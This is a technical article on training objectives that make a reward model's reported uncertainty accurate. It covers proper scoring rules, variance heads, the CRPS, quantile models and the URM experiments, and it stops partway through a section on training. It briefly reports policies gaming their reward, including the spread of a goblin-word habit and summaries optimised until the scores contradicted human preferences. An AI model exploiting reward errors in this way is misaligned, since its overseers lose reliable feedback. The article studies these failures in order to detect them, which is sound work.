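# Which training objectives make a reward model's reported uncertainty honest

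## What a reward model's uncertainty is and what makes it honest

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores responses to prompts. Developers use it in place of human judges when they train a language model by trial and error, because this training involves scoring far more responses than people could read. The reward model learns from a limited set of human or AI judgements and then scores the other responses. Some reward models also output a second number meant to show how uncertain each score is. A network can easily output a meaningless number, so anyone who plans to rely on it needs to know what would make it correct.

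In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer against a known solution, so the reward need not come from a reward model. Open-ended requests rarely allow this. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that developers have lately turned to rubrics for such requests. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria that a language-model judge marks one by one and combines into a single reward. Reward models that output a single score are also still used. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) used one with 8 billion parameters for chat prompts, and in some runs paired it with an automatic checker for mathematics.

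### From judgements to scores

Reward models learn from human judgements in the form of ratings or comparisons. For the dataset *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators rated single responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model can learn from such ratings by ordinary regression, in which training adjusts the network to minimise the average squared difference between its score and the rating. The best single score for a response is then the mean of its ratings.

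In a comparison, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. *HelpSteer* uses ratings partly because the work of comparing responses grows with the square of their number, while the work of rating them grows linearly.

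Comparisons contain no scores, so a reward model needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The Bradley-Terry loss for one comparison is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). If the winner leads by 1 the loss is 0.31, and if the winner trails by 1 it is 1.31, so training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. OpenAI's researchers fixed the zero point by shifting all scores until the responses that their labellers had written averaged zero.

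### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the language model itself, which is called the "policy" in this setting. After the reward model scores the policy's responses, an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

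Both methods search for high scores, and a score can be high because the response is good or because the reward is wrong. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mild case of a wrong reward. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI traced much of the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, that signal tended to score outputs with the creature words higher than outputs to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to conversations where the personality was switched off. Users' complaints first prompted an investigation, and nothing in the scores had indicated a problem.

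Developers want a measure of uncertainty so that they can act on doubtful scores before training uses them. They can penalise a doubtful score by lowering it, filter out the response, or send it to a stronger and more expensive judge. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tests both penalties and filtering; one experiment keeps only the half of the training pairs with the lower uncertainty. All of these remedies depend on the reported uncertainty being accurate. If it is too small on bad scores, the penalty misses them, and if it is too large on good ones, training loses useful signal.

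### Why one score cannot carry its own uncertainty

Suppose five annotators compare responses A and B, and three choose A. A hard label records only that A won, so a three-to-two vote looks the same as a five-to-nothing vote. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for preference strengths of 0.51 and 0.99. A soft label records the share of annotators who chose A, here 0.6.

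Soft labels keep the split, but the Bradley-Terry model has only one place to put it. Write z for the gap r(A) − r(B). With a soft label of 0.6 the loss becomes

−0.6 log σ(z) − 0.4 log(1 − σ(z))

and its slope with respect to z is σ(z) − 0.6. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(z) equals 0.6, at a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. For a soft label of 0.99 the best gap would be about 4.6. Disagreement does affect the scores, then, but all it can do is shrink the distance between them, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, observe.

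A small score gap can have different causes. Annotators may split 60 to 40 over two bland, nearly identical recipes because there is little to choose between them. The same split may occur between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to whether gold or silver makes the better gift, because some readers strongly want detail and others strongly want brevity. The Bradley-Terry model assigns a gap of 0.41 to both pairs. It treats each response's appeal as its score plus random noise with the same spread for every response, so it cannot give a divisive response more noise than a bland one.

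The necklace question comes from real data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual annotations behind two preference datasets and found that annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Most of the disagreement came from taste or vague prompts, and only a minority of cases came from mistakes in a response. A standard regression reward model trained on aggregated ratings scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the winner, and 1.34 points apart when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. Training on every annotator's label separately did not fix this. In theory, the gaps on divided pairs should have shrunk more than they did, because separate votes of three to two add up to the same loss as a soft label of 0.6.

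The obvious fix is to give the reward model a variance head, a small extra layer that takes the same internal representation of the prompt and response used to compute the score, and outputs the spread around the mean score. Fang and colleagues pass this output through a function that keeps it positive. Lou and colleagues have the network output the logarithm of the standard deviation, which also ensures that the spread is positive. In either design, the reward for a response becomes a normal distribution with its own mean and variance, so the distribution can be wide for a divisive response.

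### Label disagreement and model ignorance

Suppose five annotators rate a response 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. The mean is 3, and the squared deviations from it add up to 4, so dividing by five gives a variance of 0.8. (Dividing by five treats these annotators as the whole population; to estimate the variance of a larger pool from them, we would divide by four.) Another response might receive five ratings of 3. A model with a single output would ideally score both responses 3, while a variance head should output 0.8 for the first and 0 for the second. On the helpfulness scale of *HelpSteer2* (2024), a successor to HelpSteer, the first response's ratings would range from partially helpful but missing the overall goal (2) to "extremely helpful" (4).

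This spread is label disagreement, also called aleatoric uncertainty. Asking five hundred annotators instead of five would measure it more precisely but would not eliminate it.

Annotators would have almost nothing to disagree about when judging an answer to "21343 × 39414 = ?", because anyone with a calculator can check it. But a reward model trained only on conversation has no good basis for scoring that answer. Its uncertainty is model ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about the right score that comes from limited data and would shrink with more. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the distinction.

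One way to measure model uncertainty is to train the same reward model several times and compare the scores. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models identically and used them to score the same pairs of responses on a scale from 1 to 20. For the better response in each pair, the median variance across the ten models ranged from 3.81 on chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts, a standard deviation of about 2 points. Some of this variance is harmless, because one model may score everything higher than another. Such shifts don't affect the variance of the gap between two responses' scores, which averaged 2.37 on chat prompts and only 0.09 on reasoning prompts.

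The two kinds of uncertainty add up. If several models are all plausible given the data, then

total variance = average label variance + variance of the models' mean scores

as *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, sets out. For the response with ratings of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, plenty of similar training data would bring all the models close to a mean of 3, and the total would be 0.8 + 0 = 0.8. For the multiplication, suppose that half of the models score the answer 1 and half score it 4, and that each predicts no disagreement among annotators. The total is then 0 + 2.25 = 2.25.

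A developer who confuses the reward model's ignorance with disagreement among people can act on the wrong one. When choosing which responses to send to annotators next, the developer should look for ignorance, because new labels reduce it. More labels help very little when people disagree about a response. Penalizing disagreement steers the policy away from responses that some users would dislike, while penalizing ignorance steers it away from responses whose scores may be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the two separately for this reason, using an ensemble of networks for ignorance and several annotations of each item for disagreement.

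A variance head learns from the spread of labels, so by design it measures disagreement. It may also capture some of the model's ignorance. Lou and colleagues tested theirs on multiplications of random numbers, as a stand-in for unfamiliar material, and the variance was much larger than on responses from the training set. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one rather artificial kind of unfamiliar input, and nothing in the training forces the variance to rise on other kinds.

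### What an honest report requires

From here on, a report of uncertainty is honest if it equals the quantity it stands for, and the word implies nothing about intention. For the response with ratings of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, an honest report of label disagreement is 0.8. An output of 0.01 would greatly understate the disagreement, and an output of 3 would greatly overstate it.

The definition is meaningful only once we specify which quantity is uncertain. In *RewardUQ*, each response has one fixed true reward and only the annotators' choices are random, so uncertainty about the reward comes entirely from lack of knowledge. In the variance-head model of Lou and colleagues, the reward itself varies, and its variance represents disagreement. The same reported value of 0.8 could therefore be honest under one interpretation and badly wrong under the other.

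Honest uncertainty also does not guarantee a good score. If every annotator happened to enjoy goblin metaphors, label disagreement would be zero and a report of zero would be honest, but the policy would still learn to overuse those metaphors. Methods that use uncertainty to catch reward errors tend to assume this case does not occur. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* explicitly assumes that the size of the reward's error stays within a bound set by the uncertainty.

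Whether a report is honest depends on four conditions. We can check the two about the loss and the labels with algebra, but we need experiments to check the two about training and use.

1. The loss is lowest at the true uncertainty. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. It fails if the loss rewards a small spread for its own sake: when Lou and colleagues drew a random score from the reported distribution and minimised its squared distance from the rating, the spread fell to around 0.01.

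2. The labels identify the true uncertainty, meaning that no other value would explain them equally well. Comparisons alone fail here, because, as Fang and colleagues prove, doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, so that a variance of 0.8 and a variance of 3.2 fit the data equally well.

3. Training reaches the minimum. It can fall short if the variance grows to cover the errors of a mean that has not yet fitted the data, since a large variance then weakens the pressure on the mean to improve.

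4. The result holds on the responses that the reward model later judges. Optimisation can carry a policy far from the training data: in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers pushed policies harder and harder against a reward model until its scores ran opposite to human preferences, and an uncertainty that was accurate on ordinary summaries has no guarantee of staying accurate out there.

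## Choosing a loss: which ones are lowest at the true variance

We can test a loss before training a model. We assume the labels for a response follow a known distribution, calculate the average loss for every variance the model could report, and check whether the average is lowest at the true variance. Some reasonable-looking losses fail this test. In 2024, Lou and colleagues used one of them to train a reward model that outscored a 340-billion-parameter model on a standard benchmark.

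### Proper scoring rules

The theory began in weather forecasting. In 1950 Brier looked for a way to score probability forecasts so that forecasters could not gain by stating a probability they did not believe. McCarthy, better known for designing the Lisp programming language, stated the general condition in 1956. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review what has grown from this. Write S(P, Q) for the average loss when the report is the distribution P and the labels actually follow Q. The loss is proper if

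S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q

so that no report does better on average than the truth. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the same definition with the sign reversed, because they treat the score as a reward to maximise. (Developers do use such scores as rewards when they train a language-model judge to state its confidence.)

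A reward model has to report a different distribution for each response, but it may have only one label for each. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that a strictly proper loss, averaged over all responses and their labels, is lowest only when the reported distribution matches the true label distribution for almost every response. They also prove that only strictly proper losses have this property. A network trained with a strictly proper loss can therefore learn the spread from single labels in principle, if it is trained on enough similar responses.

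The guarantee holds only if the model can report the true distribution. A head that outputs a mean and a variance can report only normal distributions, and whole-number ratings from 0 to 4 never follow one exactly. So we also need to know which losses are lowest at the true variance even when the assumed distribution has the wrong shape.

### Why variance cannot be learned alone

Different losses are minimized by different summaries of the same labels. If five annotators rate a response 0, 4, 4, 4 and 4, the mean, 3.2, gives the lowest average squared error, and the median, 4, gives the lowest average absolute error. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a loss that doesn't match the quantity being forecast can rank a poor forecast above a good one. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, one forecaster always gave the true expected value and another always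 gave 0.05. The constant forecast had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 versus 0.97) but a much higher squared error (7.61 versus 5.07).

Statisticians call a feature of a distribution elicitable if some loss has its lowest average only at the feature's true value. The mean and the median are elicitable but the variance is not, and an example with two simple responses proves this.

No loss that scores only a reported variance against one label at a time can always be lowest at the true variance. Suppose every annotator gives response A a 2 and every annotator gives response B a 4. Both variances are 0, so a loss that worked would be lowest at a report of 0 when the label is 2, and also when the label is 4. If half of the annotators rate a third response 2 and half rate it 4, its average loss is the average of those two losses, so it is also lowest at 0, even though the true variance is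 1.

If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable feature, every mixture of them must have that value too. Gneiting traces this rule to Osband's 1985 work and to a 2008 paper by Lambert, Pennock and Shoham, who coined the word "elicitable".

A loss can be lowest at the true variance if the model also reports the mean. The variance equals the mean of the squared labels minus the square of the mean label, and we can learn each mean with its own loss. For the ratings 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 from the previous section, the squares average 9.8 and the mean is 3, so the variance is 9.8 − 9 = 0.8. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015) uses this argument to prove that the mean and variance are jointly elicitable for every distribution with a finite variance.

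*Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) explores another option, losses that take several labels at once. For example, half the squared difference between two independent ratings of the same response equals the variance on average, so we could train a single output to predict that quantity with ordinary squared error. For the response that splits annotators between 2 and 4, two random raters agree half the time (giving 0) and differ half the time (giving 2), which averages to the correct variance of 1. This method doesn't work if the dataset keeps only one number per response.

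### The Gaussian likelihood loss

Most variance heads learn from single labels, with a loss that trains the mean and the variance together. The Gaussian likelihood loss treats the label y as a draw from a normal distribution with the reported mean m and variance v, and takes the negative logarithm of the density at y. Without its constant, the loss is

½ log v + (y − m)² / (2v)

A large v makes errors cheap, because it divides the squared error, but it also raises the first term. To find where the two effects balance, let the labels have true mean μ and true variance s². The squared distance from a label to m is then s² + (m − μ)² on average, and the average loss is

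½ log v + (s² + (m − μ)²) / (2v)

For any v, this is lowest when m equals μ. Its slope with respect to v is

1/(2v) − (s² + (m − μ)²) / (2v²)

which is negative for small v, positive for large v, and zero at v = s² + (m − μ)². When the mean is right, the best variance to report is therefore s², the true one.

For the ratings 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, with the predicted mean correct at 3, the average loss is 0.39 at the true variance of 0.8. It rises to 1.20 when the reported variance is a quarter of the true value (0.2) and to 0.71 when it is four times the true value (3.2). Understating the disagreement raises the loss more than overstating it by the same factor, which is a reasonable property in a safety tool.

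The labels don't have to be normally distributed, even though the loss comes from a normal distribution, because the derivation uses only their mean and variance. If half of the annotators give a response a 1 and half give it a 5, the loss is lowest when the model reports a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, which are the true values.

The drawback is that this loss, also called the Dawid-Sebastiani score, does not distinguish between forecasts with the same mean and variance, as *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) notes. A response that people either love or hate gets the same report as one with a bell-shaped spread of opinions and the same mean and variance. For the first response, the reported normal distribution peaks at 3, even though nobody gave that rating.

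The derivation also covers a model with the wrong mean. Suppose the model scores our response 2 when its ratings average 3. The variance that minimizes the loss is then 0.8 + 1² = 1.8. This is the ratings' mean squared distance from the reported score, so a developer could still use it as a warning about the score, but it is more than twice the label variance of 0.8.

If all five annotators give a 3 and the predicted mean is also 3, the second term is zero and the loss falls without limit as v approaches zero. Gneiting and Raftery describe a related problem from a 2005 forecasting competition, where the labels took only certain values and contestants could improve their score by placing extremely high density on exactly those values. A reward model trained on whole-number ratings can lower its loss in the same way. Setting a small minimum for v keeps the loss bounded, but makes the model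 slightly overstate the variance when annotators agree.

### The continuous ranked probability score

Meteorologists often prefer a loss that compares whole distributions. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, takes the reported probability that a label is at most x, for every x, and measures its squared distance from what happened (0 if the label was above x, and 1 if it was not). It then adds up these distances over all x. An equivalent formula is easier to work with:

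CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the reported distribution and E stands for the average. The first term is the typical distance from the report to the label. The second compensates a spread-out report for the distance that its own spread creates.

The CRPS is strictly proper over all distributions with a finite mean, and it has the same units as the ratings. For an outlying label, it grows in proportion to the label's distance from the reported mean, while the Gaussian likelihood loss grows with the square of that distance, so one careless annotator has less influence under the CRPS. For example, when the reported mean is 3 and the variance 0.8, a stray rating of 0 gives a loss of about 2.5 under the CRPS and 5.5 under the likelihood.

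It would be natural to conclude that the CRPS is the safer choice for a variance head. But its guarantee covers the full distribution, and a variance head can report only normal ones. Consider again the response with half of its ratings at 1 and half at 5. By symmetry the best mean is 3. For a normal report with standard deviation σ, the second term of the CRPS is σ/√π, and the slope of the first term with respect to σ is √(2/π) · exp(−(y − m)²/(2σ²)). Every label lies at a distance of 2 from the mean, so the two slopes balance when

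√(2/π) · exp(−2/σ²) = 1/√π

which gives exp(−2/σ²) = 1/√2, and so σ² = 4/ln 2 = 5.77. The true variance is 4, and the best report under the CRPS overstates it by 44%.

The same calculation for the ratings 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 gives a variance of 1.10 instead of 0.8. The error can also go in the other direction. If one annotator gives a 2, eight give a 3 and one gives a 4, the true variance is 0.2, but the normal distribution with the lowest CRPS has a variance of exactly zero. No fixed correction factor could correct all three variances.

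The two losses can also rank two imperfect models differently. For the ratings split between 1 and 5, a normal report with variance 5.77 has a slightly lower CRPS than one with variance 4 (1.19 against 1.20), but the Gaussian likelihood loss is lower for the variance of 4 (1.19 against 1.22). Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and conclude that we have to choose the score to suit the application. This is a reason to prefer the likelihood loss when we care most about the head's variance.

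A developer with ratings on a short scale can avoid the problem by giving the model one output for each possible rating. On a scale from 0 to 4, the model would report five probabilities, which could represent any distribution of ratings. Both the CRPS and the logarithmic score (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual rating) would be lowest at the true probabilities. In our example, those are 0.4 for a rating of 2, 0.2 for a 3 and 0.4 for a 4, which give a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.8. The probabilities also distinguish a response with divided ratings from one with a bell-shaped spread. For whole-number ratings, a separate probability for each rating seems a better default than a normal distribution.

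### Yes-or-no labels

A comparison gives a yes-or-no label: either A won or it did not. Two strictly proper losses are in common use for such labels. If the model reports a probability p that A wins, the Brier score is (1 − p)² when A wins and p² when it loses. The logarithmic score is −log p when A wins and −log(1 − p) when it loses. If the true probability is q, the average Brier score works out to

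(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is clearly lowest at p = q. What remains at that point, q(1 − q), is the variance of the label itself. An honest probability therefore already contains an honest variance for the vote, and no variance head is necessary. (The variance of the response's reward is a harder matter.)

Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer A:

| Reported probability | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
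|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.39 | 1.85 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores both penalise overconfidence, but only the logarithmic score does so without limit. Gneiting and Raftery explain the difference using a result by Schervish. A proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted average over decision thresholds. Each threshold stands for a decision such as "accept the reward model's verdict only if its probability exceeds 0.9". The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives a threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99. So a developer who will act only on near-certain verdicts has some reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

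The Bradley-Terry loss is the logarithmic score with p equal to the logistic function of the score gap, so it is strictly proper for the probability of winning. Replacing it with another strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, would not recover the information that hard labels lose. If each hard label records the majority choice of five annotators, an option that 60% of people prefer will win about 68% of the time. A model trained on those labels would learn 0.68 with either score, and with soft labels it would learn 0.6 with either. Hahami and colleagues blame the Bradley-Terry loss for the lost information and recommend strictly proper scores, the Brier score in particular, to preserve annotators' confidence. Their advice to collect soft labels is sound, but the choice between two strictly proper scores matters much less.

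Other simple losses do not make the true probability the unique best report. The absolute error on a yes-or-no label is 1 − p when A wins and p when A loses. With q = 0.6, the average is 0.6 − 0.2p, which is lowest at p = 1, so the best report is certainty even though A wins only 60% of the time. Accuracy, which checks only whether the model favoured the winner, is proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same credit.

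### Quantiles and the quantile reward model

Instead of a variance, a reward model can report quantiles. The 0.9 quantile of a response's ratings is the value that 90% of ratings do not exceed. The pinball loss trains a report x of the quantile at level τ:

τ(y − x) if y ≥ x, and (1 − τ)(x − y) if y < x

At τ = 0.9, a label above the report x adds nine times as much loss as one the same distance below it, which pushes the report upwards. The slope of the average loss is the share of labels below x minus τ, so the loss is lowest where that share reaches τ. For the ratings 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, the average loss is 0.40 at x = 3, 0.10 at x = 4 and 0.20 at x = 5, with the minimum at 4, the 0.9 quantile of the ratings.

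A set of quantiles gives a rough picture of the whole distribution. Unlike a normal distribution, a fine enough set can take almost any shape, including lopsided shapes or shapes with two peaks. If a model correctly reported 19 quantiles of these five ratings, at levels 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95, the variance of the 19 values would be about 0.79, close to the true 0.8. Averaging the pinball loss over all levels gives exactly half the CRPS.

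Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, built a reward model this way. Dorka froze a Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. For each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, honesty and code style, Dorka then trained separate linear layers for those 19 levels on top of the frozen model's internal representation. The ratings came from eight datasets, with at most 60,000 per attribute. A small gating network weighted the attributes based on the prompt. Dorka trained this network on comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss on the average of the combined distribution.

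The evaluation used RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses to a prompt the higher score. The quantile model scored 91.2. ArmoRM, a similar design of the same size that reports one number per attribute, scored 90.8, and the original Bradley-Terry model scored 83.6. Most of the improvement over the original seems to come from training on attribute ratings, since ArmoRM has nearly all of it without quantiles.

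Dorka also trained two policies with reinforcement learning. One used the average of the reported distribution as its reward. The other used the average of −exp(−λr), a function that penalises low rewards r more than it credits high ones, with λ setting how strongly. Under this rule, a response that is certain to get 0.5 beats one that gets 0 or 1 with equal chance. The second, risk-averse policy ended with higher quantiles from 0.05 to 0.25 and about the same average reward. But the quantile model supplied both the reward and the measurements, so the experiment shows that the policy could raise those quantiles, but not whether real users would see fewer terrible answers.

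Neither experiment compares the reported quantiles with the actual spread of people's ratings. The pinball loss is lowest at each attribute's true quantiles, but the final distribution may be wrong even if the model learns those quantiles perfectly. The model combines attributes by taking a weighted average of their quantiles at each level, which is correct only if a response that lands at the bottom of one attribute also lands at the bottom of all the others. If two equally weighted attributes each score 0 or 1 with equal chance, averaging their quantiles gives a combined score of 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a variance of 0.25. If the attributes are independent, the combined score is 0.5 half the time and the true variance is 0.125. If one attribute is high whenever the other is low, the true variance is 0.

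### Squared error on a sampled score

Ordinary squared error trains a score well, but if the score is drawn at random from the model's reported distribution, the loss is not lowest at the true variance. In this setup, the model reports a mean m and a variance v, we draw a score r from the normal distribution they define, and the loss is the squared distance between r and the label. We draw r with a standard technique that lets the network learn through both m and v. We draw a number α from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and set r = m + α√v.

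The intuition is that the samples should come to resemble the labels. But the label and the sample vary independently, so their variances add up. The average loss is

(m − μ)² + s² + v

The first term pushes the predicted mean toward the right value. The second is the true label variance, which the model cannot change. The third is the reported variance itself, and no other term offsets it, so the loss is always lowest at v = 0. For the ratings 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, which have a variance of 0.8, the average loss is 1.6 if the model reports that variance and 0.8 if it reports zero.

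This problem was already known. Gneiting and Raftery show that the average squared distance between a random draw from the forecast and the outcome is an improper score, because the best forecast under it is a single point at the mean. They find the same fault in a published criterion for choosing between statistical models, which also adds the predicted variance to the squared error.

Unlike the sampled loss, the CRPS subtracts half the average distance between two independent draws from the report. If we subtract the same term from the sampled loss using squared distances, we remove exactly v and are left with the squared error of the mean. This loss is proper, but it doesn't depend on the reported variance, so any v scores equally well. If we use absolute distances throughout, we get the CRPS, which is strictly proper. Sampling is therefore harmless if the loss uses two samples and a suitable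 distance.

### The Uncertainty-aware Reward Model

Lou and colleagues trained their Uncertainty-aware Reward Model, or URM, with both the sampled squared error and the Gaussian likelihood. This makes it the clearest real test of the algebra. The model has 8 billion parameters and reports a mean and a variance for each attribute in HelpSteer2. To isolate the effect of the variance head, they also trained a version with an ordinary head that outputs single numbers. They repeated the comparison from two different starting models and measured each version on RewardBench:

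| Version | Starting from Skywork-RM | Starting from Fsfairx-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, unchanged | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Single-number head | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Sampled squared error | 92.9 | 89.9 |
| Gaussian likelihood | 91.7 | 87.6 |

The improper loss scored highest on RewardBench both times, and the proper loss scored below even the head with no variance. A developer who relied on the benchmark alone would pick the wrong loss for uncertainty. RewardBench measures accuracy, which depends only on which of two mean scores is higher, so replacing the predicted variances with zeros or random numbers wouldn't change the result.

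The comparison is also slightly uneven. Lou and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two separately trained models improved the sampled-error version but made the likelihood version worse, so they used a merged model for the former and a single model for the latter. Part of the gap may therefore come from the merging. In addition, the data used to train the Skywork-based model's attribute-weighting layer overlapped with RewardBench. Removing that layer made little difference overall, although the score on the hardest chat prompts fell from 88.2 to 86.4.

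Lou and colleagues suggest that the improper loss helps accuracy because random noise in the scores during training makes the model more robust when it separates good responses from bad ones. That is plausible, since noise often has this effect on neural networks. If so, the variance output is a temporary training aid whose effect fades as the variance shrinks.

And the variance did shrink. Lou and colleagues show that the loss's average slope with respect to the logarithm of the standard deviation is 2v, which is positive for every response, so training pushes the spread down everywhere. Since the slope itself shrinks along with v, the spread falls more and more slowly and never quite reaches zero. This accounts for the fall to about 0.01 mentioned in the previous section. The likelihood version kept what they call a reasonable variance for every attribute. (The 0.01 presumably refers to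 the standard deviation itself, because if it were the logarithm that the network outputs, the standard deviation would be about 1.)

Lou and colleagues interpret the shrunken output as a sign of how familiar the model is with an input, because training would have pushed the output down furthest on the kinds of response that were most common in the training data. The output might rank responses by familiarity to some extent, but its size depends on the learning rate and how long training lasted, not on how much people disagree. Lou and colleagues rightly used the likelihood version for all their studies of uncertainty.

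#### How useful the likelihood version's uncertainty was

On 2,000 held-out prompts, Lou and colleagues discarded responses whose uncertainty was above a threshold and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy was higher when the remaining uncertainty was lower. The pattern was the same for an ensemble of three URMs, where uncertainty was measured as the largest gap between their scores.

They next used the model to train policies. In the first experiment, a policy wrote several responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the reward model ranked them to form pairs of better and worse responses. The policy then learned from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without reinforcement learning, and the cycle repeated. When the policy learned from all the pairs, it did badly and even got worse, which Lou and colleagues attribute to a poor match between the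 reward model and the policy's responses. When they kept only the half of the pairs with lower uncertainty, the policy did better than one trained with a reward model built to match it.

The other experiment used PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and penalised responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Without the penalty, the trained policy beat the starting policy in 60.2% of comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. Penalties at thresholds of 10, 30 and 50 all raised the win rate, and 50 worked best. Lou and colleagues explain that the lower thresholds left too few usable responses.

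These results are good evidence that the variance carries useful information, but they provide little evidence about whether it is honest. The filter ranks the pairs by uncertainty and keeps the less uncertain half, so it would keep the same pairs if every reported variance were ten times too large. The PPO thresholds suggest that some variances were far too large. URM's total uncertainty is the sum of its attributes' variances. HelpSteer2 has five attributes, each rated from 0 to 4. The variance of each attribute is at most 4, reached when half of the annotators give a 0 and half give a 4, so the true total cannot exceed 20. Unless the researchers rescaled the ratings, any response above the threshold of 50 had a reported variance that no group of annotators could produce.

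Such values may still be useful as a warning, because they probably reflect unfamiliar responses more than divided opinions. Lou and colleagues support this reading with the arithmetic test from the previous section, but its design makes a large difference in variance almost inevitable. Their familiar examples were training responses with consistent scores, which should get a low variance whether or not the model can recognise unfamiliar inputs. The multiplication prompts also look nothing like a conversation, so a model could separate the two groups by length or by the share of digits. The three multiplication examples in the paper all have correct answers, so their high variance cannot be the result of detecting a mistake. A more informative test would compare ordinary conversation with new, similar-looking responses that contain subtle errors, since those are closer to what a policy produces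 when it exploits a reward model.

### What each loss elicits

The table lists the report with the lowest average loss in each case, assuming enough data and successful training.

| Loss | Report with the lowest average loss | What this means for the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on one number | Mean | Says nothing about it |
| Absolute error on one number | Median | Says nothing about it |
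| Squared error on half the squared difference of two ratings | Variance | Correct, but needs two independent ratings per response |
| Gaussian likelihood | Mean and variance, for labels of any shape | Correct if the mean is right; otherwise too high by the squared error of the mean |
| CRPS with a normal distribution | The normal distribution closest to the labels by the CRPS | Correct for normal labels; 5.77 instead of 4 for ratings split between 1 and 5 |
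| CRPS or logarithmic score with a probability for each rating | The full distribution of ratings | Correct |
| Brier or logarithmic score on a yes-or-no label, including the Bradley-Terry loss | Probability p of a yes | p(1 − p) for the vote; no separate variance for the reward |
| Accuracy on a yes-or-no label | Any probability on the correct side of 0.5 | Not determined |
| Pinball loss | Quantile at the chosen level | Approximately correct if the model reports many levels |
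| Squared error on one sampled score | Mean, with no spread | Always zero |

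## Training on ratings: how the Gaussian likelihood goes wrong

The Gaussian likelihood loss is lowest at the true mean and variance, but training may never reach them. Training changes a network's weights in small steps that follow the slope of the loss on a batch of examples, and with this loss the slope depends on the variance the model currently reports. If the model fits some responses badly, it may report its own errors as disagreement among annotators. It may also fit its training ratings too closely and report almost no disagreement.

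### Why badly fitted responses fall behind

With score m, reported variance v and rating y as before, the two slopes of the loss ½ log v + (y − m)²/(2v) are

with respect to m: (m − y) / v

with respect to v: (v − (y − m)²) / (2v²)

The second slope is zero when v equals the squared error, so training moves the reported variance towards the squared error of the current score, whether that error comes from noisy ratings or from a score the model has not yet learned.

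Suppose that annotators agree unanimously on each of two responses, so an honest variance would be 0 for both. The model's score for the first is off by 1, and it reports a variance of 1. Its score for the second is off by 0.1, and it reports a variance of 0.01. Both variances match the squared errors, so for the moment neither changes. The slope for the score has size 1/1 = 1 for the first response and 0.1/0.01 = 10 for the second. The slope is therefore ten times larger for the response whose score is already almost right, whereas squared error, whose slopes are proportional to the errors, would make it ten times smaller.

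This would do little harm if each response had its own weights, because the first score would still move in the right direction. But all responses share the network's weights, and when two responses need conflicting changes, the weights follow the larger gradient. The first response's score can stay inaccurate for a long time, with a reported variance of 1. A developer would conclude that people disagree about the response, even though they are unanimous.

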